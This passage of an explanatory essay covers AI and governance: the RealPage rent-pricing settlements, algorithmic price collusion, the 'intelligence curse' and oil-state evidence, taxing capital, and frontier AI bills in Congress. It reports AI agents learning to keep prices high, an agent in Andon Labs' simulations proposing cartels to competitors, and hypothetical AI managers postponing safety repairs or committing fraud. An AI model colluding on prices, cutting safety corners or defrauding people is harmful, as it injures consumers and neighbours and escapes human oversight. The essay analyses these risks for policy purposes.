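The renters sued RealPage and about 50 of the largest landlords, and a court has approved nearly $360 million in settlements, according to Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. The settlements cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use RealPage's software between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court never decided who was right.

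President Biden's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in December 2024 that pricing software had cost renters $3.8 billion in 2023 alone. If that is roughly correct, the settlements repay less than a tenth of one year's overcharge, and a landlord could conclude that the software had been worth using. Landlords dispute that renters overpaid at all.

Some states have continued to pursue their own cases. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that the large landlord LivCor agreed to pay $7 million in penalties. A group of states also told the court that the federal deal doesn't end their own claims against RealPage, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. A commentary by the law firm Taft, *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, nonetheless tells landlords they can carry on mostly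 as before. That seems right for landlords, though RealPage did have to change its product.

The enforcers had plenty of evidence in this case. Landlords had given private data to one company, people had met to discuss it, and the government's complaint could quote what they said. The programs that Calvano and colleagues and Fish and colleagues tested kept prices high without any of this. American law forbids agreements to fix prices, but it generally allows a company to match a rival's price if there is no agreement. If every landlord in a city ran a separate AI agent that read only public listings, rents might rise just as much, and the RealPage settlement would not forbid any of it.

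An agent like Fable 5, which proposed cartels to its competitors in Andon Labs' simulations, would be much easier to catch, because it would have put the offer in writing and its owner might still have the log.

### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that governments may have less and less reason to protect their citizens, even if they can see the harm clearly. They expect companies to automate junior jobs first, then more senior ones, until companies and states both get their income from AI. Neither would then gain much by investing in people. The name comes from the "resource curse", the theory that oil and minerals often make countries poorer or less democratic.

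Suppose a state spends $150,000 on a child's schooling and health care, and she later pays $400,000 in taxes. Even a ruler who cared only about money would spend the $150,000. If AI does all the work, she will never pay those taxes, and the ruler would earn more by spending the money on computers. Her schooling and health care would then depend on voters or on the ruler's conscience.

Most states still rely heavily on taxing work. Taxes on labour bring in about half of tax revenue in the European Union. In the United States, individual income taxes supplied 49% of federal revenue in the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes 35%, and taxes on company profits 11%. If about 70% of the income tax falls on wages, taxes on work supply 0.7 × 49% + 35%, or roughly 69% of federal revenue.

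Pensioners are a good reason to doubt the curse. Most no longer work, and they cost far more than they pay in, yet the American government spends more than a third of its budget on their pensions and health care. They vote in large numbers, and politicians rarely dare to cut their benefits. If votes protect people who don't work, they might also protect everyone else if AI replaces their work.

But pensioners have children and grandchildren who work, pay taxes and expect to draw the same pensions one day. No democracy has yet had an electorate in which almost nobody worked.

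### What oil did to governments

Oil states come closest to a real test, and economists and political scientists disagree about what they show. In 1995 the economists Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries that exported more natural resources in 1970 grew more slowly over the next 20 years. Using data on 113 countries, the political scientist Michael Ross reported in 2001 that oil wealth tended to make states less democratic. He suggested that governments with oil money could keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

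Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in 2011. A country may depend on oil because it was already badly governed and built little else, in which case oil didn't cause the bad government. They compared countries with their own past, using data that went back to 1800, and found no general tendency for oil to produce dictatorship. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only from about 1980. Before the 1970s, foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil. Many governments then nationalised their oil industries, which gave rulers the money to stay in power.

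If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters who gets the profits from AI. A government that collected all the profits could do without its citizens' taxes, much like the oil states after 1980. If private companies kept them, the government would still need revenue, but the companies would have the money to influence it.

Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and stayed democratic. It taxes oil profits at 78% and owns most of its largest oil company. The state puts its oil income into a fund that invests abroad, and under a spending rule, politicians should spend no more than about 3% of the fund a year. The fund reached about $2 trillion in late 2025, or roughly $360,000 for each of Norway's 5.6 million people. At 3%, that gives the government almost $11,000 per person to spend each year.

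When the oil arrived, Norway already had competitive elections, a capable civil service and voters who expected a share. Its success suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are in place before it arrives. But the Norwegian government still depends on its citizens' work, because withdrawals from the oil fund pay for only about a fifth to a quarter of government spending and taxpayers cover most of the rest. Norway's experience therefore doesn't show how it would treat citizens who contributed nothing.

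### Taxing capital instead of work

Replacing the tax revenue from work may be easier than it sounds. Suppose labour receives 60% of national income and pays 30% of it in tax, while capital receives 40% and pays 20%. The state collects 18% of national income from labour and 8% from capital, or 26% in total. If capital received all the income, a 26% tax on it would raise the same amount. That rate is higher than the 20% capital paid before, but lower than the 30% workers paid.

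A state can force a domestic company to pay tax, but companies can move their profits abroad, and multinationals already report a large part of theirs in tax havens. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on large multinationals. But in January 2026 they agreed to exempt groups based in the United States, which include most of the leading AI companies, from its main rules.

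Tax authorities would also need to know where an automated company had earned its profit. If a model trained in California runs in Ireland and manages bakeries in Brazil, the United States, Ireland and Brazil could each make a plausible claim to tax the profit.

Capital taxes do the least to change a government's motives. In the example, the state's income from workers would fall from 69% of the total to nothing. The state could afford to support everyone, but neglecting its citizens would no longer reduce its income, while annoying the companies would. Drago and Laine therefore also propose spreading AI tools widely and favouring tools that make people more productive, so that people remain worth paying. This would work only as long as a person with AI could do something that AI couldn't do better alone.

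### Public stakes in companies

A government that owns shares in a company can benefit from its profits without relying on tax. Shares can bring money or control, as two American deals in 2025 showed. In August the government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel. It benefits if the shares rise, but it has no seat on the board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Two months earlier, when Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel, the government received a "golden share", which pays no dividend but gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or closing certain plants.

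With an automated company, something like the golden share would be more useful to the government than the Intel stake, because it could include the right to inspect the company's records and replace its AI manager. The government could then see the records without waiting for a lawsuit, though it would need people who understood them.

Owning ordinary shares in a company can make a government less willing to regulate it. If the government owned a tenth of the automated bakery from the boycott example, it would receive $16,000 of the weekly profit at $4.00 a loaf, but only $2,000 once competition had pushed the price down to $2.60. The treasury would therefore earn more if the competition authority did not intervene.

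Paying the profits directly to citizens would help with this. Alaska has paid nearly all its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and politicians who try to cut it face angry voters. The dividend gives people a reason to watch the fund, but like a pension, it is safe only while they can vote out a government that cuts it.

### Rules for pricing software

Lawmakers have begun to close the gap that the RealPage case exposed. In late 2025 New York banned software that coordinates rents between landlords, and RealPage complained in court that the ban covered even public data. California made it easier to bring cases over shared pricing software. These laws cover companies that use the same software, but two companies with separate AI agents could still learn to keep prices high.

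A law against that would be difficult to write because it couldn't simply ban equal prices. Two bakeries may charge the same price because they agreed on it, because their agents learned not to compete, or because they pay the same for flour. Regulating how the agents work might be more practical. In tests by Bichler and colleagues, agents competed harder when they revised their pricing plans less often, so a regulator could limit how often companies change their prices, as Austria has done with petrol stations since 2011. It could also require companies to keep their agents' instructions and logs.

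Abandoning the consumer welfare standard would be a much bigger step. Courts could then act against a company for being too powerful, even if its bread was cheap. That would answer Critch's objection, but customers might pay more, and judges would have to decide how much power is too much. A government could also use such a vague rule against companies that had merely offended it.

### The bills before Congress

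In December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI (the most advanced models) were before the US Congress or in preparation. None is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main difference |
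|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding safety standards, liability for developers, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organisations | A model needs approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

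These bills would give the government much more power over models, and the SAFE AI Act would also let it see what happens inside the companies that make them. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the act's sponsors promise civil penalties and emergency powers. By blocking one model, a regulator could affect thousands of automated companies at once, because so many would run on the same few models.

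But the bills deal with the companies that develop AI, and barely address who controls the companies that use it. For example, the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which predates Trahan's revision, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model that escapes control, or an AI that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft.

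An automated bakery chain would fall outside almost all of this. It hasn't trained a frontier model, so it isn't a frontier developer. The gas explosion's $10 million of damage would be a hundredth of the $1 billion required. A lawful price rise in forty towns isn't a crime, and it wouldn't count as a single incident however much it cost customers over the years. Fraud is the main exception, because the definition of theft includes theft by false pretences. An AI manager that cheated people out of more than $1 billion in a single incident, with nobody overseeing it, might be covered.

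The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing human control. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, require developers to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". In effect, the centre could ban fully automated AI research. Such a rule would keep people involved in decisions at a few AI laboratories, but it would not apply to the bakeries, banks and landlords that use their models.

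Its liability rule could reach further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The bakery's neighbours might then recover their losses from a company that could afford to pay, though they would probably have to argue about whether postponing an oven repair was an unintended action. The rule wouldn't help if an AI manager harmed people by doing exactly what the owners wanted.

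The SAFE AI Act would also be slow to take effect. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the Act passed, which means September 2028 if Congress passed it in March 2027. It has only one Republican sponsor so far, and the AI industry will lobby over its provisions.

The executive branch has moved faster. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's "voluntary" framework for frontier models is already a form of licensing. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. So even an administration that prefers light regulation can act quickly against models it considers dangerous.

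Governments have a reason to act against cyberattacks and new weapons however little they need their citizens, because these threaten governments themselves. They have no such reason to insist on human judgement in a bakery chain that pays its taxes. Rules requiring an accountable human would have to come mainly from company law. In the United States, the states make company law, and Delaware is considering how to let AI manage companies with less human supervision.
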